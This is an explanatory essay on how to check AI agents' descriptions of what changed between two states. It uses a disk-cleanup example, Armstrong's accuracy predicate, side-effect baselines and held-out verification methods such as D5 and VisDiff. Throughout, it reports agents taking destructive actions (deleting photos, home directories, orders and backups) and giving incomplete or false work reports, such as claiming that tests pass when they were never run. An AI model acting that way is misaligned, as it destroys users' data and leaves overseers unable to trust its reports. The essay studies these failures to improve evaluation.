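# Checking machine-written descriptions of how two states differ

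## What a description of a state difference should get right

A state is how things are at one moment in the world, a simulation, a computer, or an image of a scene. A state difference is everything that is true in one of two states but not in the other. AI systems now describe such differences to people. For example, a software agent, which is a program built on a language model, carries out a task with tools such as a command line and then writes a message about what changed. The reader uses the message to choose between the two states, by keeping the result or undoing it, usually without inspecting either one.

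Suppose a family asks an agent to free disk space on the home computer. Afterwards, the computer has more free space. The duplicate photos, the temporary files and the only copy of a folder of videos are gone, and automatic backups are off. The family is pleased with the agent's message, which lists the free space, the duplicates and the temporary files but leaves out the videos and the backups. The message also falsely claims that compression has reduced the space the family's documents take up.

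According to Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos*, the entrepreneur Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. There was no local backup. Davidov recovered them through an iCloud function that works only within 30 days of deletion, and he knew to look for it because the agent had reported its mistake at once. If the agent had reported success instead, the 30 days could have run out before anyone opened the folder.

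Two hard disks hold too much to compare by eye, and even the record of an agent's steps is too long for most readers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The median session had 59 logged actions, and the median closing message contained four claims. On average, those claims referred to about one action in eleven. As the researchers point out, a message that covered every action would be as long as the log, so shortness alone is not a defect.

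The log is also distinct from the state difference, because many logged steps, such as opening a file to read it, change nothing, while a single command can empty a folder. Of the 355,942 actions in these sessions, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletion. A message could omit nine in ten actions without harming the reader, but omitting a single action could mean the reader loses the videos.

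### Armstrong's accuracy predicate

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to give an AI instructions such as making this world richer and less unequal. In *“Like this world, but...”* (2017), he supposes there is a predicate A(h, s, w, w′), where h is a person at a particular time and place, s is a string of text, and w and w′ are two worlds. The predicate is true when s, presented to h, is an understandable and accurate description of how w and w′ differ. A shorter version, A(h, s, w), does the same for a description of one world.

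Armstrong favours describing the difference over describing the desired world because people know too little about how the world works. They understand cause and effect poorly, so there may be no possible world that fits the instruction as spoken. Nobody knows even the basic statistics of the actual world, so a full description of it would be unrecognisable to us. A full description of a richer and more equal world would likewise strike the speaker as very unlike what he had in mind. A description of the difference avoids this problem because readers can fill in everything unmentioned from their own world. The family, for example, needs to hear only what differs from what they think, not a full inventory of the computer.

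Armstrong replaces each world with a model M made of variables, and each variable x_i has a plain-language description s_i. When two models differ only in a small set I of variables, the descriptions count as understandable if A is true of the text that lists each variable in I with its description and its two values. He also requires the variables to matter to people, so "human happiness" is a likelier entry than "electron density of Saturn".

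But a label such as "human happiness" fits its variable only in worlds that differ little from ours. In a very different world, the variable may no longer measure what people meant by the label, so a world can score well on every variable and still be a horrible place to live. The list of variables may also be incomplete, because people overlook the background features of their own lives. As a remedy, Armstrong proposes a second AI that acts as devil's advocate and looks for accurate, important facts that the model leaves out.

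The label problem also occurs in ordinary settings. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot's agent deleted his home directory during a safety test. The description "700 GB freed" would have been true, but it would have sounded like good news, because people normally free space by deleting junk.

Armstrong assumes the predicate A without constructing it, but anyone who wants to test a description has to construct it. A combines several requirements into one yes-or-no judgment. The text must be true, and h must understand it. It is unclear whether the text must also cover the whole difference, since "an accurate description of the difference" can be read either way. A few paragraphs later, Armstrong asks whether adding a fact makes one description more accurate than another. That question needs a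 finer measure, because a predicate with two values cannot always rank two descriptions. It therefore helps to separate the requirements.

### Faithful, complete and value-complete

A description is faithful when every claim in it describes a real difference between the two states. It is complete when it includes every difference of a stated kind. It is value-complete when its reader's judgment of the two states is within a stated margin of a fully informed reader's judgment.

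The last of these needs a working definition. Let V be the amount by which a person prefers the new state to the baseline, the state one compares it against. V is negative if the person prefers the baseline. Write V(s) for the figure the person gives after reading description s, and V* for the figure the same person would give knowing every difference. Then s is value-complete for that person, with margin ε, when

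|V(s) − V*| ≤ ε.

A reader who knows only s chooses wrongly when V(s) and V* have opposite signs. The distance between them is then at least |V*|, so if s is value-complete, |V*| is within the margin ε. A value-complete description can therefore lead to a wrong choice only when the two states are nearly equally good, and the reader loses at most ε.

The definition of completeness includes the words "of a stated kind" because no finite text could list every physical difference between two states, and nobody would want to read it. Every action physically changes everything, a point central to Armstrong and Levinstein's work on AI systems that change the world as little as possible (*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, 2017). Particles end up in different places, and the discrepancy grows with time. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that it hardly matters if the US president's atoms are a little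 to the left of where they would have been.

Their solution is to sort worlds into cells. They pick a very large number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all the measurements agree. In symbols, v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w, where V_w is the list of readings in world w and has nothing to do with preference. A difference is then a change in at least one measurement. For a home computer, the measurements might be the contents of every file and the value of every setting. A description can be complete with respect to those and still properly omit which physical sectors of the disk the files occupy.

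Completeness of this sort can be checked, but it is little guide to which differences are important. Value-completeness does capture importance, and it is what the family wants, but it is hard to check because it depends on V*, a judgement that nobody has made. A tester can approximate V* by showing someone all the known differences and giving them time, which works for a disk but gets harder as the states get bigger. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asked whether a world could be very bad by human standards in a way that no one could describe to us, or that someone could describe but not summarise. If so, some pairs of states have no short value-complete description, however honest its author.

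### True statements that do not help the reader

A claim about a difference has to be true of one state and false of the other. "The tax folder contains last year's return" may be true of the family's computer, but it was also true before the agent started, so it isn't part of the difference. Statements that hold in both states make a message longer and more reassuring, and a checker who asks only whether each statement is true will pass them all.

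A claim about what the agent did, such as "I ran the cleanup tool," is also weaker than it looks because it doesn't specify what changed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the step from reporting a real action to claiming a broader outcome. In one of its cases, an agent tested a plugin's startup in isolation, with a stand-in for the real client, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin would now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful message would have reported only the result of the isolated test.

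Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same step in their sessions. About a third of the claims they extracted asserted outcomes. One was "All tests pass", in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

A description can also be true but useless to its reader. In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Armstrong imagines an AI that answers a question with a statement about the ratio of certain proteins and the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit. The statement might be correct, but a layman would learn nothing from it and an expert not much more. On the home computer, "The enabled flag of the scheduled snapshot job is now 0" is a precise way to say that backups are off, but most families would miss the meaning. The predicate should therefore include the person h, because the same sentence can inform a system administrator without informing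 anyone else. Armstrong proposes measuring understanding with an exam, in which the person answers a randomly chosen question about what the AI has explained.

### The choice of baseline

On the afternoon of the cleanup, the family's phones upload forty new pictures to the computer without the agent's involvement. The description should include these pictures if the baseline is the computer's state that morning, but not if it is the state that would have come about without the agent's action.

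Most of the careful thinking about baselines comes from research on side effects, which aims to train agents to do a task without damaging things along the way. The usual method is to subtract a penalty, β · d(s; s′), from the agent's reward, where d measures the distance from the current state s to a baseline state s′ and β sets the penalty's weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed in small simulated grid worlds that the choice of s′ changes what the agent learns to do.

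In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as irreversible damage, and the agent learns to take the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. A description that uses the starting state as its baseline has a milder version of the same flaw, because it attributes the eaten sushi to the agent.

Comparison with inaction, meaning the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, removes that error. It also brings into view something that the starting state hides. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the belt, which will break when it reaches the end, and reward the agent for lifting it off. Compared with the start, the vase is whole in both states and has merely moved. Compared with inaction, it is whole when it would have been in pieces. The most valuable thing the agent did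 shows up against only one of the two baselines. (As a penalty this baseline has a drawback of its own: the agent learns to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since a broken vase is what inaction would have produced.)

Another variant compares the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This suits step-by-step reports, but it misses delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both states run on without further action and compare the outcomes. The family's backups also involve a delayed effect. Having backups off causes no loss on the day of the cleanup, but files are lost months later, when the disk fails.

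None of these baselines is right everywhere. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that for an agent driving a car on a highway, "doing nothing" means a crash, and almost any driving looks good compared with a crash. In systems as sensitive as the weather, every action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced, and most of the difference is noise. They consider the choice of baseline an open problem.

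Choosing a baseline is a little easier for descriptions than for penalties, because the reader's decision narrows the choice. A family deciding whether to undo the cleanup should read how the computer as it is differs from the computer as the undo would leave it. A family deciding whether to use the agent again needs a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The state before the agent started has a large practical advantage, because someone can save a copy of it and inspect it later. The state that would have come about without the agent has to be estimated, or found by running an untouched copy of the system alongside. In what follows, the baseline is the computer just before the agent started, and the phones upload nothing.

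### Silence and the frame problem

Armstrong's standard example of a misleading truth is the claim that a plan will reduce the incidence of cancer, when the plan would do so by killing everyone. The claim is true and easy to understand, and it describes a real difference that the plan would cause. It is misleading only because it omits the deaths.

Agents produce a less dramatic version of this quite often. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) covers agents that repeat a completed operation after an ambiguous fault, for example by sending the same email twice. Of 1,279 episodes with at least one such duplicate, 90% ended with the agent marking the task as completed. In 80%, the agent also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading the final report had no reason to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing sets of files left at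 least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

If a description lists three changes, readers assume that nothing else changed, so leaving out a fourth misleads them. Researchers in logic call this assumption the common sense law of inertia, which they formulated after trying to work without it.

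In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged, which they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose you paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden. You can't deduce from these rules that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. You have to add a rule that moving doesn't change colour, and another that painting doesn't change position. With M kinds of action and N properties, the number of such rules approaches M × N, so a hundred kinds of action and ten thousand properties would require nearly a million.

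Logicians have more or less solved the technical problem with formal systems in which properties persist by default unless there is evidence of a change, but this default doesn't show that one has found all the changes. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but a robot that updates only what its task concerns will not record that. Davidov's photographs were similarly overlooked. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reproduces the agent's explanation that its script ran a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder.

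Programmers face a version of this difficulty too. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"*, attribute the length and clumsiness of many formal specifications to the lack of any way to say that a procedure changes only what its specification names. In 2015, *Framing the frame problem*, a post on Bertrand Meyer's website, still listed this among the most vexing open problems in verifying object-oriented programs. The post announces a method that uses a program's text to compute which properties the program can change. An agent that writes new commands as it goes provides no such text to analyse in advance.

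"Nothing else changed" is harder to check than "the temporary files are gone". Looking in one folder settles the claim about temporary files, but "nothing else changed" covers every remaining property, and a single overlooked change makes it false. The only direct support for it is an exhaustive comparison, which is at least possible on a computer. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, advise operators to compare the states themselves rather than rely on the agent's report to find what needs restoring.

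A comparison supports "nothing else changed" only for the things it compares, as their own study shows. They marked every fiftieth record in the live data as a canary, a record whose loss would register as damage. In one task the agent had to repair a failing nightly report, and in 19 of 612 trials it did so by deleting orders that were not canaries. Apart from the check on task success, none of the outcomes the researchers had fixed in advance registered these deletions, which they found by reading transcripts. Similarly, in Davidov's case, a scan of the family's hard disk would not cover the other devices, to which the new folder structure had already synced.

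There is also no neutral list of things to compare. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so that turning off the fridge changes every particle. Everyone agrees that a description should ignore fridgeons, but the reason has to come from what people care about, not from logic. The same is true of relevance in general. Taking out the cup matters to someone making tea because they can now fill it, and to someone cleaning the cupboard because the shelf is now bare. Similarly, the agent's task was about disk space, but the family cared about much more than that.

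### The disk-space example in numbers

A checker can give each of the five changes on the family's computer a value, in any unit the family likes, and compare the changes with the claims in the agent's message.

| Change | Value to the family | In the message? |
|---|---|---|
| More free space | +3 | yes |
| Duplicate photos gone | +1 | yes |
| Temporary files gone | +1 | yes |
| Only copy of the video folder gone | −10 | no |
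| Backups off | −5 | no |
| Documents compressed (false) | 0 | yes |

Precision is the share of claims that name real differences. Three of the four do, so precision is 3/4, and the description is not faithful. Recall is the share of real differences that the claims cover, here 3/5, so the description is not complete. This recall figure counts a temporary file and the family's videos as one item each. If each difference is instead weighted by the absolute size of its value, the claims cover 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 out of a total of 20, and weighted recall is only 5/20. A reader who adds up what the message contains gets +5 when the true figure is −10, so the family keeps a result it would have wanted to undo.

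With values that simply add, the size of the reader's error follows directly:

V(s) − V* = (value the reader gives to false claims) − (value of the omitted differences).

Here the error is 0 − (−15) = 15, so the description is value-complete only for someone who would accept a margin of 15. When the false claims have zero value to the reader, the error cannot exceed the total absolute value of the omissions, which is (1 − weighted recall) × 20. The error reaches that limit here because both omitted differences have negative value. Plain recall sets no such limit, because a description could cover 99 of 100 differences and omit the only one that matters to the reader.

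Other messages that the agent could have written make the contrast plainer.

| Contents of the message | Precision | Recall | Weighted recall | Reader's judgement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gains and the false claim | 3/4 | 3/5 | 5/20 | +5 | 15 |
| Three gains | 1 | 3/5 | 5/20 | +5 | 15 |
| Three gains, backups off | 1 | 4/5 | 10/20 | 0 | 10 |
| Three gains, videos gone | 1 | 4/5 | 15/20 | −5 | 5 |
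| Videos gone, backups off | 1 | 2/5 | 15/20 | −15 | 5 |
| Videos gone | 1 | 1/5 | 10/20 | −10 | 0 |

Removing the false claim makes the description perfectly faithful but doesn't help the family. A message with only the two losses leads to the right decision, even though it has lower recall than the original. In the last row, a single claim gives the reader exactly the right total because the omitted gains (+5) and the omitted loss of backups (−5) happen to cancel. This description is therefore value-complete even at a margin of zero, yet the family still wouldn't know to turn the backups on again. Value-completeness concerns only the choice between these two states, and a reader who also wants to repair the new one needs more than the right total.

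Measurements on real agents rarely weight changes by importance. The omission rate that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report, 0.906 on average, is one minus recall, with each action counted once. Kaya and colleagues did check reports against measured damage. Of 739 trials with damage, 123 ended with no report, and at least 26 of the 616 written reports missed or denied the change. That rate is low, but a report passed if it named any one of the changed objects, so a report that mentioned an emptied staging table but omitted a lost backup would have counted as accurate.

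The lost backup has a real precedent. One of their tasks gave the agent a database disk that was 95% full and told it to reduce the usage, and agents dropped, among other things, a complete backup copy of the orders table. A second copy is the obvious thing to delete for anyone thinking only about space. The lost backup also shows where adding up values goes wrong. The family valued the removal of its duplicate photos at +1, assuming the originals were safe. With backups off, each duplicate was a spare, and removing it may have negative value. When differences interact like this, adding their separate values doesn't give V*. The tester has to show the family all five changes together and ask for one judgement of the whole.

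## Using a description to classify held-out examples

Scoring the messages about the family's computer required a full list of the changes and their values, which testers seldom have. Researchers who compare large collections of text use a test that doesn't need such a list. They treat a description of how two groups differ as a rule for sorting examples, and count how often the rule correctly sorts examples that were not given to the proposer, the model that wrote the description.

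Take two piles of customer reviews, one for Air Canada and one for its low-price subsidiary. A model reads some of each and proposes that the subsidiary's reviews more often mention a lack of legroom. The test then goes like this:

1. Before the proposer reads anything, the tester sets aside part of each pile. These are the held-out examples.
2. The proposer reads the rest and writes the description.
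3. The tester draws reviews from the held-out part and hides which pile each came from.
4. A verifier, which may be a person or a second model, judges whether each review mentions a lack of legroom.
5. The tester looks up the piles and counts how well the judgements separate them.

Holding examples back guards against descriptions that fit only by coincidence. If three of the five subsidiary reviews shown to the proposer described a delayed flight to Cancún, "mentions Cancún" would sort those reviews well but fail on the next hundred.

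### Classification accuracy and the validity score

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, compare examples two at a time. Let x₁ be a random example from group 1 and x₀ a random example from group 0. For a description s, let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people consider x₁ to fit s better than x₀ does, and 0 otherwise. The classification accuracy is the average over random pairs:

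CA(s) = E[h(x₁, x₀)].

A perfect rule scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

A follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, takes examples one at a time. (The researchers call their task D5, a convenient name for the study too.) Here T(s, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that s is true of example x. The validity score is the difference between the two groups' averages:

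val(s) = E[T(s, x₁)] − E[T(s, x₀)].

If 30% of the subsidiary's reviews and 14% of the parent airline's mention a lack of legroom, the validity score is 0.16. These percentages are invented, but 0.16 is the score human judges gave this description in the D5 study.

The two measures are closely related. Suppose each judgement is a plain yes or no. In a random pair, the rule is right if only x₁ fits the description and wrong if only x₀ does. If both fit or neither does, the verifier has to guess and is right half the time. The chance that only x₁ fits, minus the chance that only x₀ fits, equals the validity score, so

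CA(s) = (1 + val(s)) / 2.

A validity score of 0.16 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 0.58. A description can name a real difference and still sort examples only a little better than chance. That happens here because most reviews of either airline don't mention legroom.

### Swapping the examples to cancel position bias

Human judgements cost money, so in 2022 Zhong and colleagues replaced most of them with a question-answering model called UnifiedQA. They showed it two sentences, A and B, and asked, for example, "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" A model may lean towards "yes", or towards whichever sentence comes first, so they asked twice with the sentences in opposite positions. Write J(s, x₁, x₀) = 1 if the model answers yes when x₁ comes first, and 0 if it answers no. The estimate of h is then

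ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ [J(s, x₁, x₀) − J(s, x₀, x₁) + 1].

The verifier scores 1 if it answers correctly in both orders and 0 if it answers wrongly in both. If it answers yes both times, it hasn't distinguished between the sentences, so it scores ½.

Suppose out of 100 pairs the verifier judges 60 correctly in both orders and says yes to everything in the other 40. If the tester always puts the example from group 1 first, the score is 100 out of 100. With the swap it's 60 + 40 × ½ = 80, the score expected from knowing 60 answers and guessing the rest. The swap removes only position bias. A bias towards longer sentences, for example, would remain because it applies in either position.

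### Proposing and verifying in 2022

The proposer in this early system was GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments). That left room for five samples from each group, followed by an instruction to complete a sentence about how group 1 compares with group 0. Random samples from overlapping groups may not show the difference, so the researchers trained a small classifier to find typical members of each group. They built ten prompts from the most typical 5% of samples, ten from the most typical 20% and ten from all the samples, and took two completions of each, which gave 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier scored each description on 400 random pairs, and the system returned the best five.

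Proposing descriptions takes some imagination, but the proposer can work from a handful of examples, even if most of its proposals are bad, because a separate step verifies them. Verifying a description means asking a model a routine question, which it can answer hundreds of times.

The researchers used as a benchmark 54 sorting tasks for which people had already described one of the groups. They compared each system's five descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which system had written which, and counted the tasks in which at least one of the five had the same or nearly the same meaning.

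| System | Close matches in 54 tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 4 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, verifier re-ranks | 17 | 31% |
| The same, with the proposer fine-tuned | 33 | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned, verifier re-ranks | 41 | 76% |

Adding the verifier raised the count from 4 to 17 without any improvement to the proposer. The models are long obsolete, so the absolute figures are out of date, but later systems have kept the two-part design.

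The percentages measure agreement with human descriptions, but a description can be correct without matching the human one. One of the 54 tasks came from a dataset that several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. For the "objective" group, the system proposed "is a plot summary of a film". The raters gave this the lowest grade because it didn't resemble the human annotation. According to the paper that introduced the dataset, however, the objective sentences came mostly from plot summaries and the subjective ones from film reviews, so the system had correctly identified what separated the groups.

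Another experiment used classification accuracy to compare the system's descriptions with a person's. The researchers sorted Wikipedia sentences into 64 clusters and picked ten at random. One researcher read 20 samples from each of the ten and wrote a description of it. He then chose the best of the system's five descriptions of each cluster, and crowdworkers made the judgements used to score both. The system's descriptions averaged 0.80 and his averaged 0.77. A gap of 0.03 means little with only ten clusters, and his selection favoured the system, but the result suggests that a model could already match a person who reads 20 samples.

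Part of the method was loose by current standards, because the researchers drew the 400 pairs from the same data as the proposer's samples and used them to choose among all 60 candidates. A useless description has a true accuracy of 0.5, but its measured accuracy on 400 pairs can easily be off by 0.025, so the best of 60 useless descriptions would score about 0.56 by luck. To get an unbiased estimate, the tester has to score the winner again on examples not used to choose it.

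### Held-out halves and human judges in D5

In the D5 study, Zhong and colleagues used this method on 675 comparison problems they had collected, such as lyrics by two rappers or news headlines from different years, with about 17,000 text samples in each collection. Half of each collection was for exploration, and the evaluators held out the other half for validation. The proposer received samples from the exploration half and the user's goal, such as finding out what passengers complain about. A model then estimated each candidate's validity score, still on the exploration half, and discarded those whose score could plausibly be due to chance, leaving 3,296 descriptions.

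Testing all of these with people would have been far too expensive. The researchers chose 21 that were relevant to the goal, needed no expert knowledge to judge, and looked likely to give a clear result with fewer than 200 held-out samples. Three crowdworkers judged each sample on a scale from "certainly no" (0) to "certainly yes" (1), and T was the average of their answers. This cost about $1,500 in total. Because the researchers picked promising candidates, the success rate among the 21 is weak evidence about the other 3,275.

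When many descriptions are tested, some useless ones will probably pass by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, is below 0.05. By that standard, about three out of 60 useless descriptions will pass. The Bonferroni correction is a strict remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 60 would need a p-value below 0.0008. This makes even one false pass unlikely, but it also rejects many true descriptions.

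The D5 paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict and limits the share of false descriptions among those that pass. The tester picks a tolerable share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most (k/m) × q, and keeps the first k descriptions. With q at 10%, the paper reports a cut-off of 7% and keeps 13 of the 21 descriptions. The 13th, about disasters and crimes in news headlines, had a p-value of 0.070 and a validity score of only 0.03. The standard formula would have required a p-value of at most 13/21 × 0.10 = 0.062 for that description, so it supports keeping only 12.

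For the 13 survivors, one can compare the score that people gave with the one the model had given. Six of them show the range:

| Description | People's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| "mentions children or family" | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.16 | 0.38 |
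| contains keywords about business or finance | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The model's score was higher than the human score in all 13 cases. It was two to three times as high in nine of them and five times as high in the most extreme case. The ranking of the model's scores was more reliable than their size, with a rank correlation of 71% between the model and human scores.

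Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since the model scored the descriptions on the same half of the data they were generated from. The crowdworkers' graded scale may also have pulled their answers towards the middle. A third possible cause is the halo effect, where a judge accepts a claim because the text fits something related to it. The crowdworkers' instructions warned against this with the example of a passenger who enjoyed the flight but never mentioned breakfast, whose review doesn't support "mentions that the breakfast is good".

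### How reliable current verifiers are

Since then, proposers have changed more than the test has. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts, summarises one newer method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into many separate features, most of them inactive for any given text. Researchers train one on the whole collection, pick the features that predict which group a text belongs to, and have a model describe those features. The proposals then draw on all the data, whereas GPT-3 was given ten samples at a time. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing this kind of large-scale generation with equally large-scale testing.

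Testing on held-out data remains standard. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) measures accuracy on two held-out sets, one resembling the original data and one from a different source. A description that passes only on the first set may reflect a quirk of how the data was collected. The paper also requires an effect on held-out data that is significant after Bonferroni correction.

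Most of these systems use a model as the verifier because people are too slow. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) reports that two models agreed on 95.3% of 600 judgements about whether a text fits a description. This suggests that swapping one model for the other would change few judgements, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of either, since both can make the same mistake.

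Even an accurate verifier can mislead when the quantity of interest is a difference between groups. Suppose it misses a fraction m of the true cases and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the false ones, at the same rates in both groups. The measured validity score is then

(1 − m − f) × val(s),

so a verifier with 5% errors of each kind turns a true 0.16 into 0.144. That is a mild loss. But errors that fall more heavily on one group can create a difference from nothing. If the low-price airline's passengers are angrier in general, and the verifier reads a legroom complaint into 5% more of their reviews because of the tone, a description with a true score of 0 gets 0.05. Running the verifier on a hundred thousand more reviews only makes the false result look more certain.

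Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors of this sort change a conclusion in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusions differed from those that human labels supported about 31% of the time for the best models they tried and half the time for small models. The models' labels more often hid a real difference than produced a false one, and when they did show a real difference, its size was frequently wrong.

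The risk depended heavily on what the verifier had to judge. It was 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Error rates were highest for results near the threshold of significance, approaching 70%. Of the variation that the researchers could explain, prompt wording accounted for less than 1% and model performance for 8%. Models have improved considerably since these tests, which should lower the risk but may not have eliminated it, since performance explained so little of the variation.

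The prompt's wording mattered little on average, but a determined person could still make 94.4% of the non-existent differences look significant by choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt. Testers should therefore choose the verifier and its prompt before looking at any held-out results, and publish whatever else they tried.

Even a small number of human labels can help. In these experiments, Baumann and colleagues found that using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. But such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that use human labels to adjust the model's also reduce false positives but miss more real differences, sometimes raising the miss rate by as much as 60 percentage points. A sensible way to divide the work is to let a model rank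 the candidates, as in D5, and have people judge held-out examples for the few that someone intends to act on.

### Sets of images

The method also works on images. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a system that describes how two sets of images differ. One model captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. The verifier is CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. VisDiff ranks the phrases by the probability that a random image from the first set matches the phrase better than a random image from the second. This probability, usually called AUC, is a form of classification accuracy.

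VisDiff was tested on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In the 50 hardest pairs, the differences were subtle, such as people practising yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there. On these pairs, VisDiff's first answer scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%, with half marks for partial matches. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its grades correlated at 0.80 with those of human annotators.

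Real groups are rarely so clean, so the team also swapped images between the two sets. In these trials, the first answer was right 63% of the time before any swapping and 49% of the time after 30% of the images were swapped. When the team mixed the sets completely, accuracy fell to nearly zero, as it should, because no difference remained.

In one application, VisDiff compared images that versions 1 and 2 of the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the same prompts. It proposed differences from 1,634 images and checked them on 10,000 images made with prompts from a different collection. Version 2 produced more vivid colours and, unexpectedly, more pictures with frames or borders. A direct measurement of saturation on the new prompts, which didn't depend on CLIP's judgement, also supported the colour claim, with 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1.

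### From groups of examples to pairs of states

To apply the test to states, the tester puts the states before an action in one group and the states after it in the other. Cleaning one home computer gives only one example of each, which isn't enough. But suppose the same agent has cleaned 200 home computers, and someone saved a copy of each before and after. The proposer can study 100 of these pairs and describe what the agent's cleanups tend to change. The other 100 pairs are held out for testing.

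The verifier receives two copies of one computer in random order and judges which of them the description fits better as the "after" state. Free space went up on 97 of the 100 held-out computers and stayed the same on three, so "more free space" has an accuracy of 0.97 + 0.03 × ½ = 0.985. Automatic backups were off on 10 computers before the cleanup and on 30 afterwards, so "backups are off" has a validity score of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.60. "Documents take up less space", a claim from the agent's original message, is false on every computer, so the verifier can only guess, and the resulting accuracy of 0.50 exposes the claim as false.

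Pairing makes the test more sensitive than it would be for unrelated groups. With unrelated groups, the tester can compare only the totals, and a gap as large as 10 in 100 against 30 in 100 would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries. The pairs also show that backups went from on to off on 20 computers and that none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, all 20 changes would be from on to off about once in a million tries.

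Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their two states are a language model before and after a modification, such as training on another model's reasoning. They give both versions the same prompts, so any difference in the answers comes from the modification or from chance. A proposer reads 20 pairs of answers on one topic and describes how the versions differ. A verifier then sees single answers to held-out prompts, without knowing which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q at 5%. Proposing and testing cost about nine cents per description, compared with roughly $70 for human testing in D5.

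The first test of the method used planted differences, created by instructing one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. In every run, at least one passing description named the personality, even though the prompts concerned other traits. On average, 65% of the topics yielded a passing description that named the personality. Nearly all the other topics also yielded passing descriptions, usually because those descriptions named a related trait.

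The same method also found unintended side effects. After ten small edits to a model's factual knowledge, some of which concerned Albania, the model tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers. The method also correctly rejected descriptions when there was no difference to find. For a modification meant to make a model forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 proposed descriptions passed on prompts about personality. On prompts that asked for facts about people and things, about 10 of 50 passed, and they described vaguer and less accurate answers. Testing with only the personality prompts would have missed this change.

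#### Splitting by episode

Pope and colleagues divide their data by prompt, so all the answers to a prompt go either to the proposer or to the test. The equivalent for states is to split by episode, meaning one run of the agent from start to finish with every copy saved along the way.

Suppose the agent saves ten copies of each computer during a cleanup, and the tester shuffles all the copies before dividing them. Some copies of the family's computer go to the proposer and others to the test. "The folder of holiday videos is missing" would then score well on the test copies because the proposer had recognised the computer, even though the description applies to no other. Episodes from a household that runs the agent every month also resemble each other, so it is safer to keep them all on the same side of the split.

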